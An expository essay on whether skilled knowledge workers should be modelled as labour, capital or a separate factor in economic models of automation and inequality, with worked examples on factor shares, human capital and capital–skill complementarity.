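# Whether skilled knowledge workers should count as labour or capital in models of automation and inequality

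## Labour, capital and the workers who fit neither category well

Economists who model automation usually divide an economy's income between labour, the people who work, and capital, the people who own machines, buildings, software and other productive assets. This division fits a warehouse picker and a shareholder in the warehouse better than it fits the engineer who designs the warehouse's robots. She works for her living, but she spent years and money acquiring her skill, her employer may pay her partly in shares, and her robots do the picker's job. An economist can count her with the picker, with the shareholder or in a category of her own, and the choice changes the model's predictions about wages and inequality as automation spreads.

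### Factors of production and what they earn

A *factor of production* is a category of input, such as labour or capital, whose owners receive payment for its use. Economists choose which factors to distinguish, and they separate two when combining them would hide something that matters to their question. Classical economists used land, labour and capital, and many textbooks add enterprise as a fourth. Most growth models use only labour and capital, and count land as capital. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, note that economists have traditionally grouped several different things as "capital", and they treat one of these, a fixed supply of minerals or matter, as a separate factor. Benzell and Brynjolfsson (2019), in *Digital Abundance and Scarce Genius*, add a scarce input that they call "genius".

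In the standard competitive model, each factor earns its *marginal product*, the extra output that one more unit of it yields while the other inputs stay the same. A firm keeps hiring as long as another worker would add more to output than the wage, and stops when the two are equal. Suppose $K$ machines and $L$ workers produce $Y = \sqrt{KL}$ units. With 100 of each, output is 100, and a 101st worker would raise it to about 100.5. The marginal product of a worker is therefore about half a unit, so the 100 workers earn 50 in total. By the same arithmetic, the owners of the machines earn the other 50.

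Those fractions are *factor shares*. The *labour share* is the fraction of an economy's or sector's income that pays for work, so its size depends on which income counts as pay. Automation models often use the same rule for pay. In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), output combines a bundle of tasks done by people with a bundle done by capital, factor prices equal marginal products, and the capital share rises as tasks move from people to capital. Actual pay can differ from marginal product, for instance where a firm has few competitors. The rule is an assumption about markets, not a judgement about what anyone deserves.

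### Shares of factors and incomes of people

The split of income between labour and capital (the functional distribution) differs from its split among people (the personal distribution). One person can receive both kinds of income, as a nurse with a pension fund or a shopkeeper who owns her premises does. Pay also varies enormously within labour. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Estimating the US labor share* gives the example of a highly paid chief executive and a low-wage worker, whose pay is counted in the same total. In *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?* (2026), the economist Jared Bernstein points out that the labour share could easily rise because the highest earners did better while low earners fell behind. The labour share in the Bureau's *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026) series fell again in the third quarter of 2026, but we cannot tell from that figure alone which households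 lost ground.

### Substitution and scarcity

How automation affects the owner of an input depends heavily on how easily something else can replace that input and how fast its supply can grow.

The *elasticity of substitution*, written σ, measures how easily one input replaces another, as the percentage by which firms change the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by one per cent. *AI and jobs*, a review of the field by del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), uses the example of self-checkout machines and cashiers. If σ between them is 2 and machines become 10 per cent cheaper relative to cashiers, the supermarket raises its ratio of machines to cashiers by about 20 per cent, and its spending on machines grows relative to its wage bill. If σ were 0.5, the ratio would rise by only about 5 per cent, and cashiers would receive a larger share of the combined spending.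 Inputs are substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1. The review gives pilots and autopilots as an example of complements.

When σ is exactly 1, the fall in price and the rise in quantity cancel out, so the shares stay constant. The Cobb–Douglas production function, $Y = AK^{\alpha}L^{1-\alpha}$, has this property. Labour receives the fraction $1-\alpha$ of income however much the technology term $A$ grows. Robert Solow built his 1956 growth model on this function. According to del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, economists could not use it to account for the decline in labour shares they observed across rich countries from the 1980s, so they turned to functions that let σ take other values. With a single labour input, they also could not explain why some workers gained from computers and others did not, so they split labour into separate inputs, typically high-skill and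 low-skill workers.

Supply is *inelastic* when it barely grows as the price rises. In a week of hard frost, a town's plumbers can double their rates, but new plumbers can't be trained that quickly. Most of the extra money therefore goes to existing plumbers, who would have been fixing pipes anyway. Economists call this money *economic rent*, meaning payment to an input beyond what it takes to keep it in its present use. Over ten years, supply can grow because high rates attract apprentices, so any claim that a skill is scarce needs a time horizon. Many models leave the horizon out by holding the number of workers fixed, as Jackson and Kanik (2026) do for every type of worker in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*. Higher demand for a type of worker can then move people between sectors and raise their wage, but it cannot increase their total number.

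An input that is hard to replace and whose supply grows slowly is well placed to earn more when the other inputs become cheap. Economists who treat skilled workers as a separate factor of production usually do so because they think skilled work has both properties.

### Who the skilled knowledge workers are

*Skilled knowledge workers* are people whose main work is to create or apply specialist knowledge that takes years to acquire. Entrepreneurs, engineers and researchers are the central cases, and some models also include doctors, lawyers and managers. *Ordinary labour* is work that many people can supply and that the modeller has not treated as a separate scarce input, so what it covers also varies between models.

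A university degree is a poor guide to which category a worker belongs in. Jackson and Kanik sort workers into three types by their role in production, regardless of skill level. The first type is machine-learning engineers and researchers, who build AI. The second is doctors, teachers and managers, who use AI and are not replaced by it. The third is workers whose tasks AI can do, including routine coders and data analysts, whom a classification by education would probably group with the machine-learning engineers.

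Even among the central cases, the argument for a separate category changes with the kind of worker.

A *salaried professional*, such as a staff engineer or a hospital doctor, sells hours to an employer for a wage. The employer owns what she produces and bears the loss if it fails. Her income looks like any other worker's except in size. The case for setting her apart rests on the scarcity of her skill and on the time and money she spent acquiring it. Economists call such skill *human capital*, meaning productive knowledge that a person invests in and cannot sell separately from herself. If enough newly trained competitors or a good enough program arrived, her skill would no longer be scarce, and the case would rest only on her investment.

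An *inventor or researcher* may have the same contract and salary as a doctor, but she produces techniques that others can use without her and that change what other people's work is worth. Unlike a doctor's consultations, which stop when she retires, a robot's control software can still be used after its author has left the firm. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues describe some growth models that distinguish production workers from those who increase the share of jobs that machines can do. This distinction does not depend on researchers being scarce or well paid.

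A *founder or owner-manager* works in a business and owns it. Mullin (2019), in *Three Measures of Labor's Share*, describes the typical proprietor as someone who has put both time and money into the business, so the income is best thought of as a mix of pay and return on investment. No contract separates the two. Bernstein recalls that his meagre income as a self-employed musician felt like earnings rather than profits, but he finds the distinction harder to draw for the owner of a hedge fund or of a legal or medical practice. Profit can also come from luck or from having few competitors, rather than from skill. Calling a founder a skilled worker therefore requires evidence that her profit comes from her skill, a difficulty that doesn't arise with a salaried engineer.

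### An economy with an income of 100

Suppose an economy has a total income of 100, of which ordinary workers receive 40, skilled knowledge workers receive 40, and owners of capital receive 20. These numbers are only illustrative.

| Skilled knowledge workers count as | Labour share | Capital share | Share of a third factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour | 80 | 20 | none |
| Capital | 40 | 60 | none |
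| A third factor | 40 | 20 | 40 |

Nobody's income differs from one row to the next. The labour share is 80 or 40 purely by definition.

The definition also affects which changes an economist will notice. Suppose automation moves 10 from ordinary workers to skilled ones, so that ordinary workers receive 30, skilled workers 50 and owners of capital 20. An economist who counts skilled workers as labour reports a labour share of 80 before and after, while one who counts them as capital reports a fall from 40 to 30. If instead owners of capital take 10 from skilled workers, the incomes become 40, 30 and 30. The first economist then reports a fall in the labour share from 80 to 70, and the second reports no change.

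In official statistics the disputed portion is much smaller than 40. *Capital Is Not Taking Half of America's Income*, by DiSalvo and York of the Tax Foundation, a US think tank, divides American private-sector income in the second quarter of 2026, net of depreciation and of taxes on production and corporate profits. In their breakdown, employees' pay made up 68.3 of every 100, profits, interest and rent made up 22.6, and the other 9.1 went to the owners of proprietorships and partnerships. The capital share is 22.6 if that 9.1 counts as labour income and 31.7 if it counts as capital income. The range is narrow because national accountants count every salary as labour income, however rare the worker's skill.

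Krueger (1999), in *Measuring Labor's Share*, instead split each worker's pay into a return to "raw" labour and a return to human capital. He estimated that raw labour's share of US national income fell from 13 per cent in 1959 to 5 per cent in 1996. By that estimate, most of what the accounts call labour income was a return to skill. The exact figure depends heavily on the method, since a calculation from the actual wages of teenagers with at most eight years of schooling gives more than 22 per cent for 1996. Krueger's division differs in kind from the one in the economy of 100, because even a warehouse picker has some schooling and experience, and Krueger counts the return on them as human capital.

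### Three questions in one

To ask whether skilled knowledge workers should "count as" labour or capital is to ask several things at once.

Forecasting wages requires knowing which inputs to production skilled workers can replace, which they complement, how fast their numbers can grow and whether their work changes the technology that everyone else uses. The form of their pay hardly matters for this purpose.

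Researchers who study wealth need to know who owns the income stream. An engineer's future salary depends on her continuing to work, and she cannot sell it or leave it to her children. If she holds shares in her employer, she can do both with them, and they may pay her long after she has stopped working.

The rules that statisticians and tax authorities use to record this income can be arbitrary. Platypus Economics' *No, the K-Shaped Economy Isn't Over* uses the example of a one-person consulting firm, whose owner is also its only worker. If the firm is an S-corporation, a type of *pass-through business* (one whose profit the US government taxes as the owners' personal income and not under the corporate income tax), she can often cut her tax bill by reporting less of her income as wages and more as profit. Owners of C-corporations, which do pay the corporate income tax, have the opposite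 incentive. For unincorporated businesses, the Bureau of Labor Statistics has to guess how to split the owner's income. It counts each hour the owner works as labour income at the average hourly pay of employees, even if the owner is a partner in a law firm, and counts the rest as capital income. For 17 quarters between 1981 and 1987, this method gave owners as a group more labour income than their total income, which implied that their capital income was negative.

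Three engineers might do identical work on warehouse robots but be paid in different ways. One draws a salary. Another draws a smaller salary and receives shares. *Capital Gains Can Be Labor Income* (Marginal Revolution, 2026) notes that if such shares rise in value, US tax rules tend to count some of the gain as capital income. The third owns a consulting firm and takes most of her income as profit. A model of wages should treat all three alike, because their work has the same effect on output and on the pickers' jobs, but a study of inheritance should separate the first from the other two, who own something they can pass on. Official figures will record the three incomes differently. In the economy of 100, if skilled workers received 24 of their 40 as salary and 16 as profit that statisticians assign to capital, the recorded labour share would be 64. A consistent definition would give 80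 if skilled workers counted as labour, or 40 if they counted as capital.

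## In what ways skill resembles capital and in what ways it does not

A warehouse robot counts as capital under every common definition. Its owner paid for it in advance, it produces income for years, it wears out, and the owner can sell it, borrow against it or leave it to their children. An engineer's skill has only some of these properties. The table compares the robot with the engineer's skill and with the robot's control software, which, like patents and data, is *intangible capital* (productive assets without physical form).

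| Property | Warehouse robot | Control software | Engineer's skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes investment to build | Yes | Yes | Yes, in fees, time and lost pay |
| Yields a return for years | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Loses value | Yes, from wear and better models | Yes, from better programs | Yes, from new techniques, forgetting and retirement |
| Owner can sell it | Yes | Yes | No, she can only hire herself out |
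| Owner can pledge it for a loan | Yes | Sometimes | Hardly |
| Heirs can receive it | Yes | Yes | No |
| Others can copy it | Only by building another robot | Yes, almost free | Only by learning it themselves |
| Earns while its owner does nothing | Yes | Yes | No |

Skill resembles capital in its role in production, because someone gives up resources now to get more output later, but it resembles capital much less in how it is owned.

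A robot wears out with use, whereas an engineer usually gets better at her job with practice. Parents can pay for a child's degree, but the child still has to do the learning. An engineer can write down a technique, but the document is a separate asset that her employer may own. If AI could learn her skill, copying it might become as cheap as copying software.

### The case for capital

Theodore Schultz argued in a 1961 article that workers had become capitalists by acquiring valuable knowledge and skill, and that economists who ignored this investment could not explain why output had grown faster than hours worked and machinery. Gary Becker's encyclopedia article *Human Capital* describes capital as assets that "yield income and other useful outputs over long periods of time", and schooling fits that description.

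Becker (1964), in *Investment in Human Capital*, analyses training in the way that a firm would analyse buying a machine. If training costs $C$, including the pay a student gives up, and raises her earnings by $k$ a year for $n$ years, its rate of return $r$ is the one that satisfies

$$C = \frac{k}{r}\left[1-(1+r)^{-n}\right].$$

Suppose, using invented figures, that a doctorate costs an engineer $200,000, mostly in lost pay, and then raises her earnings by $20,000 a year for the 35 years until she retires. If the whole cost falls at the start, her return is about 9.6 per cent a year, which she can compare with the return on shares or a small business.

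If the extra pay lasted forever, the return would be 10 per cent. A long career brings it close to that, so retirement matters little to someone who trains young. If a new technique made her doctorate worthless after 15 years, the return would fall to 5.6 per cent. If it did so after ten, she would only get her money back, a return of zero. The same arithmetic applies to a student who graduates 15 years before retiring, and Becker uses it to explain why most people who train are young. He quotes a children's book on working elephants, which says that ten years of training are worth the expense because the animals usually live for more than sixty.

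The return also depends on how many other people have the skill and how much employers want it. American college graduates earned about 45 per cent more than high school graduates until the early 1960s, according to Econlib's *Human Capital*. The premium rose to almost 60 per cent during that decade and fell below 50 per cent in the 1970s. The fall led some economists to doubt that education made people more productive at all. A degree might only signal to employers that its holder was already able. The engineer's private return would be 9.6 per cent in either case, but if her doctorate were purely a signal, paying for more doctorates would not make anyone a better engineer.

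Schultz himself later had doubts about adding skills together. In *The Reckoning of Education as Human Capital* (1970), he pointed out that economists can value education by its cost or by the earnings it will bring, and that the two differ in a growing economy. The doctorate cost $200,000, but at an interest rate of 5 per cent its future earnings are worth about $327,000. Schultz also thought that a single total hid the differences in return that drive growth. A model that combines the skills of doctors, coders and robotics engineers into one stock cannot show a new program making the coders' skill obsolete while the engineers' becomes more valuable. He had the same complaint about totals for machines and buildings, so it is a reason to model inputs in more detail, whether skill counts as labour or capital.

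### Control and ownership

In *The Problem with Human Capital Theory* (1975), Samuel Bowles and Herbert Gintis accepted that schooling makes workers more productive. But as Marxists, they objected that treating skill as a kind of capital eliminated labour as a category and made every worker a capitalist. Classical economists had used "capital" to mean both a claim on future income and control of the means of production, such as machines and buildings. An engineer's degree gives her a claim on future income, but it doesn't give her control of the means of production unless she can use it to start her own business.

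Bowles and Gintis also distinguished *labour power*, the capacity to work that an employee sells, from *labour*, the work she actually does. A wage contract gives the employer her labour power for certain hours, but how much work he gets from her depends on how he organises, supervises and motivates his staff. Her interests may conflict with his, whereas a robot has no interests that could conflict with its owner's.

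Part of this disagreement is verbal, since Becker did not claim that a degree gave anyone control of physical capital, and both sides agreed that degrees raise earnings. But they disagreed about why, which changes some predictions. In Becker's theory, people move into the occupations that reward training best, which lowers pay there. Returns on different kinds of training should therefore move closer together, apart from differences in risk and liquidity. Bowles and Gintis saw no reason to expect this, because they thought much of the return on schooling came from exercising authority over other workers. Black and female employees, whom firms tended to bar from supervising anyone of another race or sex, would therefore gain less from schooling.

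Such a gap is weak evidence for their theory, because ordinary discrimination in hiring and pay could also cause it. The effects of automation might distinguish the two explanations better. If a warehouse manager earns her salary through skill that complements robots, more robots should raise it, but if she earns it through her authority over the pickers, it should fall as the pickers leave.

Thomas Piketty (2014), in *Capital in the Twenty-First Century*, excluded human capital for a different reason. He was measuring wealth and defined capital as all nonhuman assets that people can own and exchange on a market. Nobody can own another person's skill or buy it permanently. Slavery was an exception, as Piketty recognised, so his reason depends on the law as well as the nature of skill.

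Daniel Kuehn (2018), in *Human Capital in the Twenty First Century*, replies that this is not a sufficient reason, because Piketty's "fundamental laws of capitalism" do not require that capital can be sold. The first law is $\alpha = r\beta$, where $\alpha$ is capital's share of income, $r$ is the rate of return and $\beta$ is the value of capital divided by annual income. In the economy with an income of 100, owners of capital receive 20 and skilled workers receive 40. If the 20 is a return of 5 per cent, the capital is worth 400, or four years' income, and its share is 5 per cent times 4, or 20 per cent. If we value the skilled workers' 40 the same way, total capital is worth 1,200, or twelve years' income, and its share is 60 per cent. The law holds in both cases because it is an accounting identity.

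Counting skill as capital changes what a study of wealth finds. *Capital and Wealth in the Twenty-First Century* (2015) points out that human capital has grown enormously over the last 300 years, and concludes that the constant ratio of wealth to income in Piketty's data is an illusion. It adds that human capital, which Piketty leaves out, is more equally distributed than tradable assets. We should expect this, because one person can own a thousand robots but can acquire only as much skill as fits into one working life. A robot has the same effect on a picker's wage under either definition, but Piketty's definition suits a study of inheritance better because nobody can inherit skill.

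### Why investors cannot own a skilled person

People cannot sell themselves, and this limits investment in skill however capital is defined. Becker noted that human capital "cannot be sold and is rather poor collateral on loans", so he expected people to want a higher return before investing in it. Schultz thought credit was especially scarce for poor people. He cited research on American farm families who could not raise the money to move or retrain when demand for skills changed.

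Founders face a similar difficulty. Oliver Hart and John Moore (1994), in *A Theory of Debt Based on the Inalienability of Human Capital*, model an entrepreneur who needs an investor's money but cannot bind herself to stay with the project. If she leaves, the investor can seize the equipment but not her skill.

Suppose a machine costs 20 and brings in 10 a year for three years if the founder runs it, but only 4 a year without her. With an interest rate of zero, the project returns 30 on an outlay of 20, so it is worth doing. But once the investor has paid for the machine, the founder can threaten to quit unless he accepts better terms for her. Without her, he would get only 12 from the machine. Under the model's bargaining rules, he gets half of the 30, or 15, because that is more than 12. He can foresee this, so he will not lend more than 15, and the project goes ahead only if the founder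 has 5 of her own.

If the founder's skill were a machine, the investor could buy it with the rest of the equipment, and the problem would not arise. Nor would it arise if she were easy to replace. If the machine brought in 8 a year after another manager's pay, the investor could count on 24 and would lend the full 20. Her power therefore comes from both her scarcity and her freedom to leave. The even split is a simplification, but any rule that lets a scarce founder take enough of the gains after the investor has paid will stop some profitable projects.

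She can still sell her work for a short time. In an example from the 1991 working paper of the same article, an entrepreneur whose project earns 10 a year can commit to one year's work for a wage of 2, but not to two years on those terms, because at the start of the second year she could raise her wage to 5 by threatening to leave. An employed inventor may likewise be able to bargain for a share of profits that she does not formally own.

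### The older case for a separate factor

Nineteenth-century economists had other reasons for setting skilled people apart. Alfred Marshall wrote in *Principles of Economics* (1890) that it was sometimes best to count "organisation" as a factor of production alongside land, labour and capital. He meant the way a business, a trade or a country arranges its work. This is broader than any one manager's skill, and a firm can keep much of it when the manager leaves.

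In the 1880s the American economist Francis Walker argued that an employer's profit was a rent of ability, like the rent a farmer pays for better land. Suppose three employers each have costs of 100, including what they could have earned working for someone else, and their goods sell for 100, 120 and 150. The least able makes no profit, and the other two make 20 and 50 because they manage better. Walker reasoned that these profits did not come out of wages, since all three employers pay their workers at the same rate.

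One person's pay can include both rent of ability and return on investment. If engineers would take a doctorate for a 6 per cent return, extra pay of about $13,800 a year would be enough to attract them, and the engineer with the $20,000 premium would be receiving about $6,200 in rent. Once she has graduated, however, she cannot recover the cost of her training. She might stay in the job for a much smaller premium, so over a few years most of the $20,000 may be rent.

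W. H. Mallock, an English critic of socialism, went further than Walker and claimed that "Ability" differed in kind from labour. He defined labour as affecting only the worker's own task, and ability as affecting the work of any number of other people at once. He was already making this case in 1887, when the socialist Henry Hyndman replied to four of his articles in *Wealth and Ability*. In 1909 the Labour politician Keir Hardie complained that the working classes had not shared in the growth of national income. Bernard Shaw recounts in *Socialism and Superior Brains* (1910) that Mallock immediately wrote to *The Times* that employers and inventors of exceptional ability had produced the increase.

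Shaw replied that Mallock had confused people who have ability with people who own land and capital. Even if an inventor did produce the increase, that would not justify paying dividends to a shareholder who has never invented anything. Shaw was attacking Mallock's defence of property, but his distinction also gives modellers a reason to keep skilled people separate from capital.

Mallock's definition describes something real, since a new warehouse layout can change the work of every picker in the building, but it does not follow that the designer produced all of the extra output. Suppose 100 pickers pack 1,000 boxes a day, and a new layout raises this to 1,500. Output would fall by 500 without the designer, but to zero without the pickers. How much the designer can charge depends on how many other people could have designed an equally good layout. If there are ten of them, she may earn little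 more than a picker, however many people her work affects.

### Who gains from AI

Shaw's distinction between ability and property has returned in arguments about AI. In *From human capital to asset ownership*, the sociologist Gerbrand Tholen (2026) argues that human capital theory cannot explain who gains from AI, and proposes two mechanisms instead. Under *substitutability*, graduates lose bargaining power because employers can buy cheap AI to do work that only graduates could do before. This happens whichever company supplies the AI, and competition between suppliers makes it worse for graduates. Under *enclosure*, a few companies control the chips, cloud services and leading models that AI tools depend on. Their customers cannot easily switch, so these companies can charge for access and keep gains that would otherwise spread to workers and other firms.

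Human capital theory can explain substitutability quite easily. A cheap substitute for an engineer's skill shortens the time over which her training pays, as when her doctorate lost its value after 15 years. Enclosure is a better objection, because a theory of why people invest in skill explains little about who owns the tools they work with. However, some of Tholen's evidence concerns a trend that began before generative AI had reached many workplaces. The lower-paid 60 per cent of American graduates earned less in 2019 than in 2000.

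Tholen also answers critics who doubt that AI companies are collecting rents. Some point out that many of these companies lose money. Tholen replies that they are still investing and already charge for access. Marxist critics say that true rents should appear as returns persistently above the average, which even the leading technology firms do not earn. Tholen replies that the argument concerns how these companies get their income and does not require unusually high profits. This reply is hard to reconcile with the claim that the companies capture the gains. If competition keeps their returns ordinary, much of the benefit must be going to someone else, perhaps their customers or their own highly paid staff.

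Tholen expects senior AI engineers to do very well, along with investors and technology executives. Many of these engineers may own shares, but they could command high pay without them because few people can do their work and the companies that own the models need it.

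## What automation does in models with only labour and capital

An economist who uses a model with only labour and capital has to count these engineers as one or the other. Such models remain popular because they show who gains from a new machine in a few lines of algebra. They also make a prediction about the return on capital that is hard to reconcile with what has happened over the last forty years.

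### Why the return on capital should rise

Write output as $Y = F(K, L)$, where $K$ is the quantity of capital, $L$ is the quantity of labour and $F$ is the technology that turns them into output. Assume there is no pure profit, so that workers and owners of capital receive all income between them. If labour's share of income is $s$, the wage $w$ and the return on a unit of capital $R$ are

$$w = \frac{sY}{L}, \qquad R = \frac{(1-s)Y}{K}.$$

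Suppose the software in every warehouse robot improves overnight. Firms have no time to buy more robots or hire more people, so $K$ and $L$ stay the same. Output $Y$ rises because the advance lets the same inputs produce more. If labour's share $s$ also falls, capital's share $1-s$ and output have both risen while $K$ has not, so the return on capital $R$ must rise, whatever the form of $F$.

If the skilled count as labour in the economy with an income of 100, workers receive 80 and owners 20. If the new software raises output to 110 and cuts labour's share to 75 per cent, workers receive 82.5 and owners 27.5. If it raises output only to 103 with the same fall in share, workers receive about 77 and owners about 26. Wages rise in the first case and fall in the second, but the return on capital rises by more than a quarter in both. Wages can therefore rise while labour's share falls, and *Resolving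 the automation paradox* (2026) fits a production function to each of several countries to estimate how much they gain when the share falls by one point.

Benzell, Brynjolfsson and Saint-Jacques (2021), in *Digital Abundance Meets Bottlenecks*, use the accounting result to argue against two-factor models. Labour's share of income has fallen in many rich countries since the 1980s. If automation was the cause, the return on capital should have risen, but real interest rates fell. They also estimate capital's income in American non-financial corporations by multiplying the capital stock by the return that investors required, calculated from bond yields, inflation and depreciation. On this measure, capital's share of the sector's income fell from 29.5 per cent in 1984 to 17.1 per cent in 2012. They conclude that the share lost by labour and capital went to a third factor.

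One way to resist this conclusion is to argue that the rise in the return to capital may be temporary, since a high return encourages firms to buy more machines, and the return falls as $K$ grows. In models with a single long-lived household, it falls back to its original level, so this argument doesn't explain why the return would end up lower than before. In models where young workers save for retirement out of their wages, the return may not fall at all, because a fall in labour's share also reduces saving.

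Another possibility is that technology was improving more slowly than it seemed. If output grows little, wages and returns can both be lower than expected, as Benzell and colleagues accept. A glut of saving could also have pushed interest rates down. But cheap finance should have led firms to invest more, whereas the investment rate of American non-financial corporations was flat or falling.

The most serious difficulty is that the accounting result concerns the return on capital, for which a bond yield is only a proxy. Ohanian, Orak and Shen (2021), in *Revisiting Capital-Skill Complementarity, Inequality, and Labor Share*, cite an estimate that the return on productive capital in the United States rose from 6 per cent in the 1980s to about 10 per cent in the late 1990s, then fell back to about 8 per cent. Those figures are consistent with a two-factor model. Benzell and colleagues object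 to a similar estimate because it treats all income that isn't pay as a return on capital, including any pure profit and any reward for skill that firms record as profit. The two sides therefore disagree about who earned the income left over after wages and interest, which cannot be determined from the interest rate alone.

### Whether cheap capital lowers labour's share

The accounting result applies only if labour's share falls. Whether it does depends, in the simplest models, on the elasticity of substitution σ. The constant-elasticity (CES) production function is

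$$Y = \left[\alpha (A_K K)^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + (1-\alpha)(A_L L)^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right]^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}},$$

where $A_K$ and $A_L$ are the productivity of capital and of labour, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of capital. If each factor earns its marginal product, the ratio of capital's income to labour's is

$$\frac{RK}{wL} = \frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\left(\frac{A_K K}{A_L L}\right)^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}.$$

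The exponent is positive when σ is above 1, so more or better machines raise capital's share. It is negative when σ is below 1, so better machines raise labour's share. The table shows the effect of doubling $A_K$ in the economy of 100 while the numbers of machines and workers stay the same.

| σ | Output | Wages | Return on capital | Labour share afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | +13% | +20% | −17% | 85% |
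| 1 | +15% | +15% | +15% | 80% |
| 1.25 | +16% | +12% | +29% | 78% |

Wages rise in every row. At 0.65 the owners of capital lose, because doubling the quality of machines is a bit like doubling their number while the number of workers stays the same.

The elasticity of 1.25 comes from Karabarbounis and Neiman (2014), in *The Global Decline of the Labor Share*, who attributed about half of the global fall in labour's share to cheaper investment goods, especially computers. Labour's share of corporate income fell from about 65 to 60 per cent after 1975, while the price of investment goods fell by 25 per cent relative to consumer goods (Karabarbounis and Neiman, 2013, the working-paper version). Comparing long-run trends across countries, they found that labour's share had fallen most where investment goods had become cheapest, as an elasticity above 1 implies.

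We can check the "half" by hand. In their model, without markups, capital's share is proportional to $R^{1-\sigma}$, and in the long run $R$ moves in line with the price of investment goods. If capital starts with 35 per cent of income and $R$ falls by a quarter, an elasticity $\sigma$ of 1.25 raises capital's share to 37.6 per cent, an increase of about half of the five points. If $\sigma$ is below 1, the explanation fails, because the same fall in price reduces capital's share. With $\sigma$ at 0.65, for example, capital's share falls to 31.6 per cent and labour's rises by more than three points.

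Most direct estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour are below 1, as Karabarbounis and Neiman acknowledged. *The Elasticity of Factor Substitution Between Capital and Labor* (Knoblach, Rößler and Zwerschke, 2016) combined 738 estimates for the United States and put the long-run value at 0.6 to 0.7. An expanded version with 2,419 estimates, *The Elasticity of Substitution Between Capital and Labour in the US Economy* (2020), widened the range to 0.45 to 0.87. *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution* (Gechert, Havranek and colleagues, 2021) collected 3,186 estimates from 121 studies. The average was 0.9, but the noisier studies tended to report larger values, a sign that researchers and journals favour positive, statistically significant results. Correcting for this lowered the average to 0.5, and giving more weight to the methods that Gechert and colleagues prefer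 lowered it to 0.3, with an upper bound of 0.6.

One of those preferences bears directly on Karabarbounis and Neiman's estimate of 1.25, which comes from comparing countries. Such studies tend to find higher elasticities than studies that compare industries, and Gechert and colleagues trust the industry studies more, though they admit that such choices are subjective. Karabarbounis and Neiman compared countries because this picks up slow adjustment over 15 years or more and doesn't use the worldwide fall in labour's share that they were trying to explain. They also allowed for rising markups and for two types of labour, and neither changed their conclusion much. However, Glover and Short (2019) used the same data on labour shares and investment prices, allowed for the time economies take to reach a new long-run position, and estimated an elasticity near or below 1. Cheaper capital is therefore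 a doubtful explanation for labour's falling share.

σ is also probably not a fixed property of an economy that better data would eventually reveal. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* mentions an old objection from economists in Cambridge, England, that robots, lorries and office blocks do not always add up to a meaningful quantity of "capital". Adding up different kinds of labour raises a similar problem. If robots replace pickers and complement engineers, an elasticity between capital and "labour" averages two opposite relationships and will change with the mix of workers. The estimates of 0.65 and 1.25 also rest on data that count every salary as labour income, so they may not apply if an economist moves the engineers into capital.

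### One advance under two classifications

The effect of reclassifying the engineers is simplest to see in the Cobb–Douglas case, where σ is 1. If skilled workers count as labour, the economy of 100 has the production function $Y = AK^{0.2}L^{0.8}$. Doubling the productivity of capital multiplies output by $2^{0.2}$, or about 1.15. Income shares stay constant, so pickers, engineers and owners of capital all earn about 15 per cent more.

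If skilled workers count as capital, the function becomes $Y = AK^{0.6}L^{0.4}$. Doubling the productivity of everything in the capital category multiplies output by $2^{0.6}$, or about 1.52, and the pickers' wages also rise by 52 per cent.

The pickers gain more in the second calculation because it describes a different advance, not because the engineers have been relabelled. "Capital" in the second calculation includes the engineers, so doubling its productivity doubles the productivity of each engineer as well as each robot. An economist who counts engineers as labour can describe the same advance by doubling the productivity of the robots and of the engineers separately. Output then rises by a factor of $2^{0.2} \times 2^{0.4}$, which is again 52 per cent. If only the robots improve, an economist who counts engineers as capital should raise capital's productivity by a factor of only $2^{1/3}$,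 or 26 per cent, because engineers earn two-thirds of the category's income. Output then rises by 15 per cent, as in the first calculation.

The forecast depends on which inputs the technology improves, and labelling skilled workers as capital makes one assumption about this easier to overlook. Someone who reads that AI will double the productivity of capital, and applies that to a model that counts engineers as capital, has assumed that AI will make engineers twice as productive, which may be right but needs its own evidence.

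Neither version can describe inequality between pickers and engineers. When σ is 1, every group's income grows at the same rate, however technology changes.

### Splitting labour by skill

Krusell, Ohanian and colleagues (2000), in *Capital-skill Complementarity and Inequality*, built the best-known model that treats skilled and unskilled workers as separate inputs. They wanted to explain why the *skill premium*, the ratio of skilled to unskilled wages, had risen sharply in the United States from about 1980 even though the supply of skilled workers was growing. Extra supply should have lowered the premium, so demand for skilled workers must have grown faster than supply. Many economists attributed this to "skill-biased technical change" that nobody could observe directly. Krusell and colleagues looked instead to the growing stock of equipment, which they could measure.

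Their production function has four inputs: structures $K_s$ such as buildings, equipment $K_e$, unskilled labour $U$ and skilled labour $S$. It combines them in stages:

$$Y = A K_s^{\theta}\left[\mu U^{a} + (1-\mu)\left(\lambda K_e^{b} + (1-\lambda) S^{b}\right)^{a/b}\right]^{(1-\theta)/a}.$$

The inner bracket joins equipment and skilled labour into a bundle, roughly "engineers with their computers", and the outer bracket combines this bundle with unskilled labour. The elasticity of substitution between unskilled labour and the bundle is $1/(1-a)$, which Krusell and colleagues estimated at 1.67. The elasticity between equipment and skilled labour is $1/(1-b)$, which they estimated at 0.67. Equipment therefore substitutes for unskilled workers and complements skilled ones, a pattern called *capital–skill complementarity*.

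If the efficiency of each group stays constant, the growth of the skill premium is

$$g_{\text{premium}} = (1-a)(g_U - g_S) + (a-b)\,c\,(g_{K_e} - g_S),$$

where each $g$ is a growth rate and $c$ is equipment's share of the income that the bundle earns. The left-hand term is the effect of supply, and it lowers the premium when skilled labour grows faster than unskilled. The other term raises the premium whenever equipment grows faster than skilled labour, provided $a$ is larger than $b$. When equipment becomes cheaper, firms buy more of it. Each engineer then has more equipment to work with, which makes her much more valuable because the two are complements, and a firm can use the enlarged bundle in place of some unskilled work.

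Suppose we ignore structures and let unskilled workers, skilled workers and owners of equipment start with incomes of 40, 40 and 20. With the elasticities of 1.67 and 0.67, doubling the quantity of equipment changes these incomes as follows.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Unskilled workers | 40 | 43 |
| Skilled workers | 40 | 52 |
| Owners of equipment | 20 | 18 |
| Labour share, skilled counted as labour | 80% | 84% |
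| Labour share, skilled counted as capital | 40% | 38% |

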